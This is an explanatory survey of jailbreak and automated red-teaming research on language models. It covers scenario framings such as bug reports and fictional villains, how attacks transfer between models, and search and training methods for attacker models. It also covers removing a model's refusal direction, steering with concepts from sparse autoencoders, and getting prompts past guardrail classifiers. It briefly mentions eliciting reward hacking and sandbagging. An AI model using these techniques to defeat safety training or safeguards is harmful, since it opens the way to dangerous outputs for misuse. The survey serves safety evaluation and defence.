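# Finding the scenarios in which AI models stop refusing, and whether they carry over from one model to another

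## Scenarios, refusals and what it means for a weakness to transfer

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. The training works fairly well on plain requests but less well when the same request is placed in another context, such as a software bug report or a scene in a story. A model that has just refused may then answer in full. Red-teaming is the practice of deliberately looking for such failures before someone malicious finds them. Much of it is now automated, with one language model writing the test prompts, a second replying, and often a third grading the replies. These searches take time and money, and many of the most capable models run only on their providers' servers, so researchers have begun to use what a search finds on one model as the starting point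 for testing the next. Whether this works depends on how far the models share weaknesses.

### How a model comes to refuse

A refusal is a reply that declines the request, with or without an explanation. Models learn to refuse mostly during safety training, which follows their general training on text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example prompts paired with good replies, including refusals, and adjust its parameters to make such replies more likely. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and developers adjust the parameters further to favour the kinds that score well.

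OpenAI used to grade those replies by whether the model refused prompts that showed harmful intent and complied with the rest. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that this is brittle because the model learns when to refuse, which depends on how the prompt reads, and learns much less about which outputs do harm. In one example, o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, refused a bluntly worded request but answered a neutral, technical request for the same information.

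Their remedy, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, grades the output instead. Each reply gets a safety score and a helpfulness score between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. A dangerous reply gets no reward, however useful it is, while a reply that gives only safe, general information can still get a substantial one. In a controlled comparison, this method made replies safer on requests with both innocent and harmful uses, and left safety about the same on openly malicious ones. Many replies now fall between refusal and compliance as a result, which makes refusals harder to count.

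*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) traces a related fault to stock refusal phrases in the training examples, which encourage a model to rely on superficial cues. Its evidence concerns the opposite error, refusing harmless requests that look harmful. But a model that relies on superficial cues should also miss harmful requests that look harmless, and a scenario can make them look that way.

### Jailbreaks, scenarios and prompt injection

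A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to answer requests that its safety training taught it to refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a jailbreak as a transformation that turns a base request into a new prompt. Some transformations add strings of nonsense characters or put the request into code. A scenario keeps the underlying request but changes the context around it.

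*Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (Peng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) writes the wrapped request as T_s(x), where x is the request and s is the scenario. *GUARD* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has a simpler version, in which the scenario is a template and the tester joins the question to it. Keeping s and x separate is useful because a tester can use the same scenario with many requests or try one request in many scenarios.

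Jailbreaks are easy to confuse with prompt injection. In indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in an email or web page that an AI assistant will later read, and the assistant follows them as if they came from its user. In a jailbreak, the adversary is typically the user, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, distinguish the two by mechanism, defining an injection as an attack that overrides the instructions of an application or a user. An attack that makes a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is therefore an injection, even though it doesn't involve safety training. A persona trick typed into a model with no system prompt (the standing instructions an application supplies) is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there are no such instructions to override. Some attacks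 are both. Scenario testing is jailbreak research because the tester types in both the request and the scenario around it, then checks whether the model still refuses.

### Counting successes

A model might answer 5 of 100 harmful requests when each is asked once in plain words, but 30 when each is framed as a bug report. These numbers are invented, but the bug-report framing comes from Peng and colleagues, who found it with Concept2Scenario, their method for deriving scenarios from a model's internal workings.

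A judge decides whether a reply counts as an answer. The judge may be a person, a rule that looks for stock phrases of apology, or another language model. Rules take little compute, but Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) point out in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that a reply without an apology may still contain nothing harmful. Model judges can also check the content, but they make mistakes, and their error rate varies with the model being tested.

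The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a response that the judge counts as harmful compliance. Here it is 5% without the scenario and 30% with it, a gain over baseline of 25 percentage points.

The source model is the one on which the tester found the scenario, and the target model is the one on which the tester tries it next. Suppose the target answers 3 of the 100 requests in plain form and 11 when they are written as bug reports. The weakness has carried over, but the gain is 8 points, compared with 25 on the source. The search may account for little of that gain. If the target answers 9 of the requests when they are put in scenarios that a language model made up without a search, the gain over control is 2 points, and most of the effect came from using any scenario at all.

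These counts are all based on one try per request. A search's query budget is the number of attempts it may make on the target. ASR rises with the budget because a request usually counts as a success if any attempt succeeds. If each independent try has a 5% chance of getting an answer, the chance of getting at least one answer in 20 tries is 64% (1 − 0.95^20).

The effect is large in practice. In an earlier evaluation, Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from 2023, answered 31% of 160 requests when each was asked once, in plain wording. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each request, at a setting that makes replies more random, and got 83%. Neither evaluation used a jailbreak, but their judges differed, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

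### Three things a tester can carry to another model

"The attack transferred" can mean that the exact prompt also worked on a second model, that the same scenario worked on a second model in new words, or that an attacker model trained against one system succeeded against another.

Transfer is simplest to test with an exact prompt. In *JailbreakSkill*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a library of procedures that an attacker model uses to rewrite requests, some of them scenarios and some closer to codes. They took seven procedures that had worked well against GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 and used each to write one prompt per request. They then sent the identical text to the model the procedure was developed on and to two others. The success rate could fall or rise on the other models. Prompts from one procedure developed on GPT-5.4 succeeded on 44.4% of requests there,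 22.2% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and none on GLM 5.2. Prompts from another procedure developed on GPT-5.4 succeeded on 46.5% of requests there, 77.2% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 58.4% on GLM 5.2.

A result like the drop to zero doesn't show whether the scenario itself has stopped working. GLM 5.2 may resist the whole idea behind the procedure, or it may resist only that wording and comply with another. Only testing new text written around the same scenario can distinguish the two. The difference also affects how long a finding lasts. Jin and colleagues observe that the prompts people post online soon stop working because developers patch them. They broke 78 such prompts into recurring components and recombined these into new scenarios.

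The reverse inference also fails. A prompt can work on two models even though the scenario it belongs to works on neither, because it may succeed only through the way it happens to be phrased.

An attacker model carries a learned way of writing prompts from one target to another. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) calls such models investigators. *TROJail* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small one to attack a single victim model over several turns of conversation, then tested it on three models it had not been trained against. After training against Mistral-7B, it reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 94.3% on Mistral and averaged 55.9% on the other three. After training against Llama-3.1-8B, it reached 80.6% on Llama and 82.2% on the others. *TROJail* concludes that training against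 a model that is harder to attack produces a more general attacker.

That is plausible, but the two averages cover different targets. Each excludes the model that the attacker was trained against, so the Llama-trained attacker's average omits one of the harder models. On targets that both attackers were tested against, the results were mixed. Against Gemma-2-9B, on the HarmBench set of requests, the Llama-trained attacker scored 80.2% and the Mistral-trained one 48.0%. Against Qwen2.5-7B they scored about the same, at 85.5% and 86.3%.

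An attacker that adapts to the target's replies can succeed on a new model with prompts and scenarios it never used on the old one, so its success is weak evidence that the two models share any particular weakness. Its failure doesn't show that they share none, because a prompt saved from the old model might have worked even though the attacker's usual approach did not.

### What a prior saves, and what it costs

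Nobody can search all possible prompts. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) allows about 10^250 different 50-token texts. They expect the effective attacks to cluster around a fairly small number of constructions. They write about prompt injection, but the arithmetic is the same for jailbreaks. A list of scenarios narrows the search to areas where an attack has worked before.

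In statistics, a prior is what one believes before seeing the data. A scenario prior is a list of scenarios already known to lower refusals, which a tester uses as the starting point for a later search. Peng and colleagues used lists of 10 to 50 scenarios and had the attacker model pick a few that suited each request. A list can also be ranked, which makes its value easy to calculate.

Suppose there are 50 candidate scenarios, exactly one of them works on a given request, and the tester has 20 queries, one per scenario.

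| Order in which the tester tries the scenarios | Chance of success | Average queries used |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40% | 16.2 |
| By a ranking with the working scenario somewhere in its top five | 100% | 3 |
| By a ranking with the working scenario in 35th place | 0% | 20 |

A good ranking saves about 13 queries and makes success certain, but a bad one removes the 40% chance of finding the working scenario by luck. A ranking therefore raises the chance of success only if it is more than 40% likely to put the working scenario in its top 20.

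Following the ranking for ten queries and then picking at random from the remaining 40 scenarios limits the harm from a bad ranking. The good ranking still succeeds in three queries on average, and the bad one now has a 25% chance of succeeding within 20. The ranking also matters less when the target is weak. If five of the 50 scenarios work, random order finds one within 20 queries about 93% of the time, so a prior can save queries but hardly raise the ASR.

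Wen and colleagues measured how much it helps to try procedures in a good order. Their system had 16 procedures and a budget of ten queries. It ranked the procedures by past success on similar requests, plus a bonus for those it had seldom tried. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, it needed 4.14 queries on average, compared with 5.98 for random order, and its attack success rate was 72.0%, compared with 63.9%. On GPT-5.4, where little worked, it saved less than half a query.

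However, the system learned each ranking on the target itself, from earlier requests, so the experiment did not test whether a ranking learned on one model works on another. Other results in the same work give some reason for caution. The procedure with the best average across all eight targets, 42.1% on a single try, scored 0.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 on AdvBench.

### Why testers start with open-weight models

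Testers running a black-box search see only the model's replies, while those running a white-box search also read or alter its internal states, the numbers it computes between prompt and reply. Outside testers can run a white-box search only on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They are limited to black-box searches on closed models, which are available only through the provider's service.

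Access to a model's internals can greatly reduce the computing needed for the search. Peng and colleagues estimated that finding scenarios for Llama-3.1-8B from internal signals took 60.9 hours on one graphics processor, while finding about equally effective ones by trying out candidates and grading the replies took 1,060.6 hours.

A downloaded model also doesn't change, so another team can rerun the test years later, whereas a provider can alter a closed model from one week to the next. Even an unaltered closed model may give different replies to the same prompt. Angell and colleagues cite two GPT-4 versions that did so at temperature 0, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness.

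The tester then uses the open-weight model as a stand-in, preparing an attack on it and sending the result to the closed target. This helps only if the stand-in shares the target's weaknesses, and Angell and colleagues describe transfer as inconsistent and hard to predict, especially when the target has had heavy safety training.

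## Search experiments that learn from the model's replies

Most automated red-teaming is a black-box search that runs in a loop. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, a judge scores the answer, and the attacker uses the answer and score to write a better prompt. The loop stops when the judge reports a success or the query budget runs out. Any method that searches inside a model, such as Peng and colleagues' Concept2Scenario, needs to outperform this black-box search.

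Learning from the replies seems to matter most on models whose developers have blocked the known tricks. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested two Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, using four families of automated attack. Both models resisted most of the attacks. Fixed ways of disguising a request had almost stopped working, and most of the successes came from searches that adapted to each reply. A later version of the study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), added a third model and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

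### Six attacks that later experiments reuse

Six attacks recur in experiments on transfer. Tree-Attack, X-Teaming and AutoDAN-Turbo explore several framings of a request. PAIR, Crescendo and DeepInception follow one framing at a time, though a tester can rerun them from a different starting point.

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) is close to the simplest form of the loop. The attacker model receives the request, its own last prompt, the target's reply and a score from 1 to 10, and rewrites the prompt. Testers usually stop after a few rounds and start a fresh run, because an unpromising framing can otherwise use up the whole budget.

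Tree-Attack (also called Tree of Attacks with Pruning, or TAP) builds on PAIR by working on several prompts at once. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (Morasso, Hameed and colleagues, 2026) used a version that keeps up to ten prompts and writes three variations of each per round. A filter removes variations that have drifted from the original request before the target sees them. The judge scores the replies to the rest, and the ten best prompts go on to the next round. One failed framing doesn't end the search, but a framing that scores well early can displace the others.

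Crescendo starts a conversation with a harmless question about the topic. The attacker model then builds each new question on the target's last reply, so that each step looks small. If the target refuses, the search removes that exchange from the conversation and tries a different next step.

X-Teaming also uses several turns but divides the work among models. A planner writes different plans for the conversation, each with its own persona, context and approach. An attacker carries out a plan, a verifier scores each reply, and an optimiser rewrites a turn when the score drops. If the plan still fails, the planner can revise it or the system can move on to another.

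AutoDAN-Turbo keeps what it learns from one request to the next. When a later prompt scores higher than an earlier one, a summariser model describes what changed and stores the description in a library of strategies. For a new request, the system looks up strategies that worked after similar replies. A tester can reuse the library as a kind of prior for another target.

In its basic form, DeepInception applies a single scenario to every request. The tester inserts the request into a fixed piece of fiction with further fictions nested inside it, sends the result, and doesn't revise anything. This makes it a useful contrast with the other five.

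### Personas and strategy cards

Attacker models tend to reuse a few tactics, so Morasso and colleagues tried to widen Tree-Attack's search by running six copies in parallel, each with a different persona, such as a curious student or an expert in the field. One model invented the personas, and another restated the request as each persona might phrase it. For each persona, the attacker also received two "strategy cards" from a set of twelve, each describing a tactic, such as role play or misspelling, with examples. The search ended as soon as any persona succeeded.

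The test used 50 requests from AdvBench against GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With Llama 3.3 70B as the attacker, the attack success rate rose from 57.7% to 97.3%. The rate also rose with four other attacker models, and all five used more queries.

| Attacker model | ASR, plain Tree-Attack | Queries per request | ASR with personas and cards | Queries per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
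| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.7% | 56 | 97.3% | 90 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 88.7% | 37 | 98.7% | 169 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 41.0% | 69 | 98.0% | 136 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.0% | 30 | 100.0% | 88 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 69.3% | 53 | 99.3% | 99 |

Extra attempts alone would have produced some of the gain. A tester could rerun plain Tree-Attack with Llama on each request that had failed, up to three runs in all. If every run had an independent 57.7% chance of success, this would also take about 90 queries per request and would reach an ASR of 92%. Actual reruns would do worse because some requests are harder than others, so the fair comparison is with an ASR between 58% and 92%.

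The wider search was not always efficient either. Compared with plain Tree-Attack, adding personas and cards raised Llama's yield from 13 to about 33 successful prompts per thousand queries but lowered Granite 3.3 8B's from 28 to 12. Morasso and colleagues attribute the drop to small models producing redundant prompts when they have many personas to play, and recommend large attacker models for such searches.

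They also tested the two additions separately. The cards alone raised Llama's ASR by 34.7 of the total 39.6 points gained, and Granite 3.3 8B's by 7.3 of 10. The personas mostly increased the number of successful prompts per request. So the rise in ASR came largely from giving the attacker a list of tactics, which is close to giving it a scenario prior. But the list came from earlier research, not from a search on another model, and several of its tactics, such as misspelling, are not scenarios.

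The prompts also carried over, in a limited sense, to two guardrail models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. Of the 437 prompts that Llama wrote and GPT-OSS 120B answered, 379 got past Granite Guardian 3.3 and 418 got past Llama Guard 3. This suggests that filters tend to classify the prompts as safe. The experiment didn't test whether a second chat model would have answered them.

In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) went further and had the attacker model invent both the request and its context, starting from only a persona. They tried a first batch of prompts on six small open-weight models and scored each prompt by how many models gave a harmful reply. They then trained a verifier to predict that score so they could sort a much larger batch without querying the models again. The attacker model rewrote prompts with low predicted scores.

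The selected prompts also worked on larger models not used in the selection. On all eight of these models, prompts with a predicted score of six out of six worked more often than those with a score of five. The success rates were 81.8% and 77.7% on GPT-4o, and 43.5% and 29.2% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are from 2024, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to current ones, but the pattern is useful for setting a prior, because a prompt that works on several source models is more likely to work on another.

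AutoRed doesn't build its prompts from plain requests, though, so there is no baseline for calculating how much the persona contributed. The attacker may have found contexts that lower refusals, or requests that models wouldn't rate as very harmful even on their own. Either could explain why GPT-4o classified 70% of the top-scoring prompts as risky, compared with 100% of those in StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests.

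### Diversity and coverage

A search can reach a high ASR by finding one trick and repeating it. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, try to prevent this by writing the goal as an optimisation problem with constraints. The search has to choose a set of prompts A that gives the highest total vulnerability score, weighted by category, subject to three conditions:

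- the set has at most N prompts;
- its diversity D(A) is at least δ;
- its coverage C(A) is at least γ, where C(A) is the share of threat categories in which at least one prompt scores above a threshold.

The search begins with prompts that a model writes for each category. It then changes their words, syntax or context, or strengthens the adversarial element, and keeps the variants that score higher or add something new. On GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of GPT-OSS 120B, it found 47 validated vulnerabilities. Under the same query budget, experts writing prompts by hand found 12, fixed templates found 18, and AdvPrompter, an earlier automated method, found 23.

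Wei and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The diversity constraint kept the search from producing only variations on one template, and the coverage constraint kept it from neglecting whole categories. A detector that compared meanings caught failures that word-matching rules missed. The researchers conclude that the improvement didn't come just from trying more prompts.

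Not all of the 47 findings are overcome refusals, because the six categories include reward hacking (satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose), sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) and misuse of tools. A scenario that brings out such behaviour often involves no harmful request that the model should have declined. The experiment is better evidence for the two constraints than for how many scenarios a search can find.

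Meta's *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader case against relying on ASR. It first criticises the fixed lists of harmful requests behind most ASR figures. A list can't include every risk, and if a developer trains a model on the list, a higher refusal rate may show only that the model has memorised it. *Jailbreak-Zero* instead starts from written policies, each describing a class of unsafe content, and leaves the attacker to find its own examples. It measures three things besides the success rate.

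Coverage is the share of policy-language combinations in which the search finds more than 1,000 distinct successful prompts in 10,000 attempts. Prompts that share too many word pairs with an earlier success don't count as distinct. Diversity is the average number of separate topics in a sample of 1,000 successful prompts. Fidelity compares the generated prompts with real users' prompts by dividing the perplexity of the real ones by that of the generated ones. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, here one that Hu and colleagues tuned on real users' prompts.

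Two searches can have the same average ASR but very different coverage. Meta's list has 14 policies and its Llama models support eight languages, which makes 112 combinations. Suppose one search succeeds with half its prompts in each of the 14 English combinations and with 5% in each of the other 98, while a second search succeeds with 10.6% in every combination. Both have an average ASR of about 10.6%, but the first has a coverage of 0.125 and the second a coverage of 1.

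With a fixed computing budget, these measures trade off against one another, since relying on the few best strategies raises coverage but lowers diversity. Hu and colleagues suggest favouring coverage when looking for risks, diversity when collecting material for safety training, and fidelity when estimating what will happen with real users. Diversity probably matters most for a scenario prior, because if a list contains fifty versions of one framing and the next model resists that framing, all fifty will fail.

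Their own search method calls into question whether the attacker needs to learn from replies. In its simplest version, the attacker model writes 1,000 to 10,000 prompts without seeing any replies. A small model, such as Llama 3 8B, stands in for the target and answers each prompt five times, and only prompts that get five harmful replies go forward. A prompt that works half the time has only a 3% chance of passing this test. Most of the prompts that passed also worked on the intended target.

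On HarmBench, Jailbreak-Zero had an attack success rate of 78% against Llama 2 7B, compared with 34% for PAIR and 36% for AutoDAN-Turbo. Against GPT-4o, its rate was 99.5%, compared with 39.0% for PAIR. Sampling many prompts and filtering them strictly can therefore work better than repeatedly revising prompts, at least on models from 2023 and 2024. The results on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 suggest the opposite, but that study didn't test Jailbreak-Zero.

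### Training an attacker when the target refuses nearly everything

In PAIR and similar methods, the attacker model's parameters stay the same, and it learns only from the record of earlier attempts. For TROJail, Xiong and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which also adjusts the attacker's parameters, with the judge's score as the reward.

Learning from the target's replies stops working when the target nearly always refuses. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, trained their attackers with GRPO, a common method that compares the prompts in a group and reinforces those that scored above the group's average. If the target refuses all 64 prompts in a group, they all score zero, so none is above average and the attacker learns nothing, even if one prompt came much closer to succeeding than the rest. If one prompt in 10,000 would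 succeed, more than 99% of the groups would contain only refusals.

The propensity bound, or PRBO, which the research lab Transluce introduced in 2025, gets round the problem by using replies from a modified target that refuses less. It then corrects for the difference between the two targets. In simplified form, let p(y|x) be the probability that the original target gives reply y to prompt x, let q(y|x) be the same probability for the modified target, and let s(y) be the judge's score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The average score on the original target is

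E_p[s(y)] = E_q[s(y) · p(y|x) / q(y|x)].

The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

log E_p[s(y)] ≥ E_q[log s(y) + log p(y|x) − log q(y|x)].

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the logarithm of the score that training is meant to raise. The trainer can estimate this bound from the modified target's replies, even if the original target has never answered, as long as all scores are above zero so that their logarithms exist.

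For example, the original target might refuse two prompts every time, but be 10,000 times less likely than the modified target to write a given harmful reply to the first prompt and 100 times less likely for the second. Direct training gives both prompts a reward of zero. PRBO subtracts 9.2 from the first prompt's reward and 4.6 from the second's, so the attacker can learn that the second is closer to working.

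Curriculum of Models, the method that Burzyński and colleagues propose, leaves the reward alone and makes the target easier at first. They fine-tuned the target to answer harmful requests, which produced a change ΔW to its original parameters W₀ that almost switches refusals off. They then made a series of targets with parameters

W_k = W₀ + (k/K)ΔW.

With K = 5, the series has six targets, which contain 100%, 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 0% of the change. The attacker starts on the weakest target and moves to the next each time its prompts get an average score of at least 60 out of 100 from the judge. The last target is the original model.

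The steps have to be fairly small. With K = 2, all three training runs reached the original model and then failed on it. K = 10 did no better than K = 5. With a threshold of 20 points, attackers moved on too early, and one run in three failed before reaching the original model.

All the tests used high-risk requests, and a reply counted as a success only if it scored the full 100 points. The attacker was Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open-weight model. In the first set of tests, the team trained a separate attacker for each request. They tested four requests on gemma-4-31b-it, an open-weight model from Google, both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and four others on GPT-OSS 120B, for a total of twelve cases.

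Curriculum of Models had the highest average success rate in all twelve cases. Against GPT-OSS 120B, between 26.4% and 61.1% of its prompts succeeded, depending on the request. Against Gemma, the range was from below 1% to 50%, and some training runs found no successful prompts. Direct training and PRBO each had a noticeable success rate in only one case, 16% and 10% respectively.

The choice of requests made direct training especially hard. The team had picked requests that a weakened target answered readily, but that a lightly prepared attacker failed to get answered in thousands of attempts. Direct training started from an attacker prepared in this way, so it had almost no successes to learn from. This is a proper test of learning from sparse rewards, but it doesn't show how often direct training would fail on ordinary requests.

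PRBO's failure surprised the team. In many runs the attacker itself kept refusing to write the attacks. On one of the requests for GPT-OSS 120B, the team removed this reluctance before training, and one run in three then had some success. Increasing the group size from 64 prompts to 256 didn't help.

PRBO did much better when one attacker trained on eight requests at once. The team then tested it on 39 requests that it had not seen in training, with these average success rates per prompt:

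| Training method | gemma-4-31b-it | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 7.0% | 56.4% |
| PRBO | 60.0% | 62.8% |
| Curriculum of Models | 44.2% | 54.3% |

Direct training's 7.0% on Gemma comes almost entirely from one of its three runs. On GPT-OSS 120B, direct training did slightly better than the curriculum, probably because a mixed set of requests already works as a curriculum. The attacker can learn on the easy requests and then apply the same approach to the hard ones. A deliberate curriculum therefore seems most useful for a single hard request. It is also affordable, at about $50 for a run on one request and $200 for a run on several.

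These results show that an attacker can learn something that works on new requests to the same model, not just a prompt for one question. They don't show that it would work on a different model. Both PRBO and Curriculum of Models also need access to the target's parameters, so a tester can use them against a closed model only through an open-weight stand-in.

Burzyński and colleagues also read some of the successful prompts and found that attackers from separate runs against Gemma had arrived at similar scenarios. These often made the target an expert or teacher and presented the request as coursework, research or quality control. In the one run they followed from stage to stage, the early prompts used openly adversarial scenarios and the later ones moved towards academic settings. If that is typical, scenarios found against a weakened model may be the wrong ones to use on a model with its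 refusals intact. The similarity between runs may reflect a real weakness in Gemma, but every attacker began as the same Qwen model, so they may simply share its habits.

### Anvil

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal, automated method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws) together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the goal as completed on October 6, and in November the company presented its automated system, called Anvil.

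Anvil runs many Claude sessions in parallel, and each session revises its prompts based on the target's replies, according to *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. Testers can supply starting strategies, such as spreading a request over several turns. The attacks must get past safeguard classifiers, the filters Anthropic places around its models, so the results don't measure refusals alone.

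Anvil competed with human testers on eight bounty questions across three generations of classifier. It found a more severe jailbreak in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties stayed open for weeks or months (Radar Digital, *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*, 2026). In a separate test on leaks of a model's hidden reasoning, Anvil had its first substantial success after 435 requests, compared with about 102,200 for human experts.

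Anvil also completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, compared with 75 for Anthropic's previous automated system on a similar budget. The older system had no tools for probing the classifiers' scores. Outside testers normally don't have these tools either, so they would probably do worse than Anvil with the same kind of search.

One use of Anvil comes close to a scenario prior. Anthropic built a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had already worked, and used it to compare new versions of its safeguards. The library cut an evaluation from about a day to three hours and still ranked the versions' strength in the same order. It only had to carry over between versions of one company's safeguards, which is easier than carrying over to another company's model.

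### The limits of the attacker and the judge

A search may find little because the attacker is weak, not because the target is strong. In Morasso and colleagues' experiment, against the same target and on the same requests, plain Tree-Attack succeeded 94.0% of the time with Kimi K2.5 as the attacker and 41.0% with Granite 4.0 H Tiny. With personas and cards, Granite reached 98.0%. The target had been vulnerable on nearly all the requests, but without them the small model had not found the prompts that showed this.

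A search may also find few scenarios in the areas where the attacker model's own safety training makes it most careful. Llama 3.3 70B consistently refused to work on one of the 50 requests, and GPT-OSS 120B wouldn't restate harmful requests for the personas, so Morasso and colleagues gave that job to Llama. According to 智东西, the safeguards on the model that drives Anvil blocked up to 97% of the sessions when Anthropic left them on.

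The judge also limits the search, because the search moves towards whatever the judge scores highly. Burzyński and colleagues had five other models grade a sample of the same replies, and different judges agreed on success or failure between 77.7% and 89.6% of the time. Their main judge, GPT-OSS 120B, tended to give its own replies higher scores than the other judges did. Grading errors only add some noise to a fixed test, but they accumulate in a loop, because a prompt that draws a harmless but impressive-looking reply gets a high score and becomes the starting point for the next round.

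Anthropic's comparison of human and Anvil attacks gives a rough idea of how much one search can miss. Claude sorted samples of both into 54 kinds of strategy. Thirty appeared in both samples, 18 only among the human attacks, and six only among Anvil's, so the human attacks covered 48 kinds and Anvil's covered 36. The formula ecologists use to estimate an animal population from the overlap between two catches gives 48 × 36 / 30, or about 58 kinds in total, which leaves roughly four that neither search found. But the formula assumes that the two searches are independent. People and a model that learned from their writing probably overlook many of the same things, so the real number is likely higher.

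## Finding scenarios inside the model: the Concept2Scenario experiments

A black-box search can find only the scenarios that its attacker model writes. Concept2Scenario, which Peng and colleagues published in July 2026, instead looks first for patterns in the target model's internal states that weaken refusal, then uses a language model to describe a situation that would produce each pattern. The method requires a measure of how strongly a model is inclined to refuse before it replies, and a way to break its internal states into parts that people can interpret.

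### Reading refusal from the hidden state

A language model processes a prompt in layers. At every layer, each token has a hidden state, a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B) that the next layer takes as input. A direction is another list of the same length. In steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction to the hidden state before the next layer processes it.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction for refusal by subtraction. They averaged the hidden states that harmful instructions produced, did the same for harmless instructions, and took the difference:

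v = μ_harmful − μ_harmless.

They removed the direction from a hidden state h by subtracting the part of h that lies along it: h′ = h − v̂(v̂ · h), where v̂ is v scaled to length one. When they did this at every layer in 13 open-weight chat models, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Qwen 7B's ASR on HarmBench rose from 7.0% to 79.2%. Adding the direction instead made models refuse harmless requests, such as one to list the health benefits of yoga.

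Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of incomplete questions and of tasks beyond a model's abilities. The directions were partly aligned. Their cosine similarities were typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. But steering along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way. A single measure of refusal is therefore a reasonable simplification, at least for harmful requests.

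Peng and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a hidden state as its input. They trained it on 2,800 examples from BeaverTails, a collection of safety-related prompts, half of which the model had refused. The refusal score of a prompt x is

r(x) = w · h_L(x) + b,

where h_L(x) is the hidden state at the last layer, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A positive score means that the probe predicts a refusal, and a higher score means a stronger inclination to refuse.

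The probe reads the model's state at one token in the markers between the user's prompt and the model's reply. To choose that token, Peng and colleagues trained probes at each candidate token, on both the safety-trained model and the base model it was made from. They picked the token where safety training had improved the probe's accuracy most.

There is good evidence that such a direction affects behaviour. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models along directions for other traits, such as sycophancy, while using a simple jailbreak. In five of the models, the alignment between a trait's direction and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how much steering changed the ASR. In the smallest model, Qwen 3B, it explained only 2%.

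### Splitting a hidden state into concepts

The individual numbers in a hidden state are hard to interpret, because a model spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the state as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Peng and colleagues gave theirs 65,536 entries, which they call concepts, and let at most 64 be active for any one token. In symbols,

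c = TopK(W_enc(h − b_enc)) and ĥ = W_dec c + b_dec.

The encoder W_enc turns the hidden state h into an activation for every concept, and TopK keeps the 64 largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder W_dec then uses the resulting list of activations, c, to build ĥ, an approximation of h. The encoder and decoder learn the concepts during training, which mainly aims to make ĥ as close to h as possible. Researchers work out afterwards what a concept stands for by reading the texts that activate it most.

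Each concept's direction, d_i, is its column in W_dec. Adding a multiple of d_i to the hidden state activates the concept, even if nothing in the prompt would have.

The team trained one dictionary for each model family on 500 million tokens, half from general text and half from BeaverTails. Each dictionary had to cover the hidden states of both the base model and the safety-trained one. At layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, the dictionary accounted for 76% of the variation in those states. The search would probably overlook a scenario that worked mainly through the remaining 24%.

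### A preliminary test with known scenarios

Before looking for new scenarios, Peng and colleagues tested whether familiar ones had directions that lower Llama's refusal score. They wrote 200 HarmBench requests both plainly and in a given scenario, and took the average difference between the two versions' hidden states at layer 27 as the scenario's direction. They scaled every direction to the same length, added each one to plain requests, and measured the refusal score again. For this step, they used only the 50 requests whose initial scores were at least 8, with a mean of 9.4.

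| Kind of scenario | Change in mean refusal score |
|---|---|
| Script for a fictional villain | −11.9 |
| Police officer's talk on preventing crime | −11.6 |
| Filling in a LaTeX table | −6.2 |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | −5.7 |
| Completing Python code | −5.2 |
| Completing obfuscated JavaScript | −3.2 |
| Question about the future | −2.2 |
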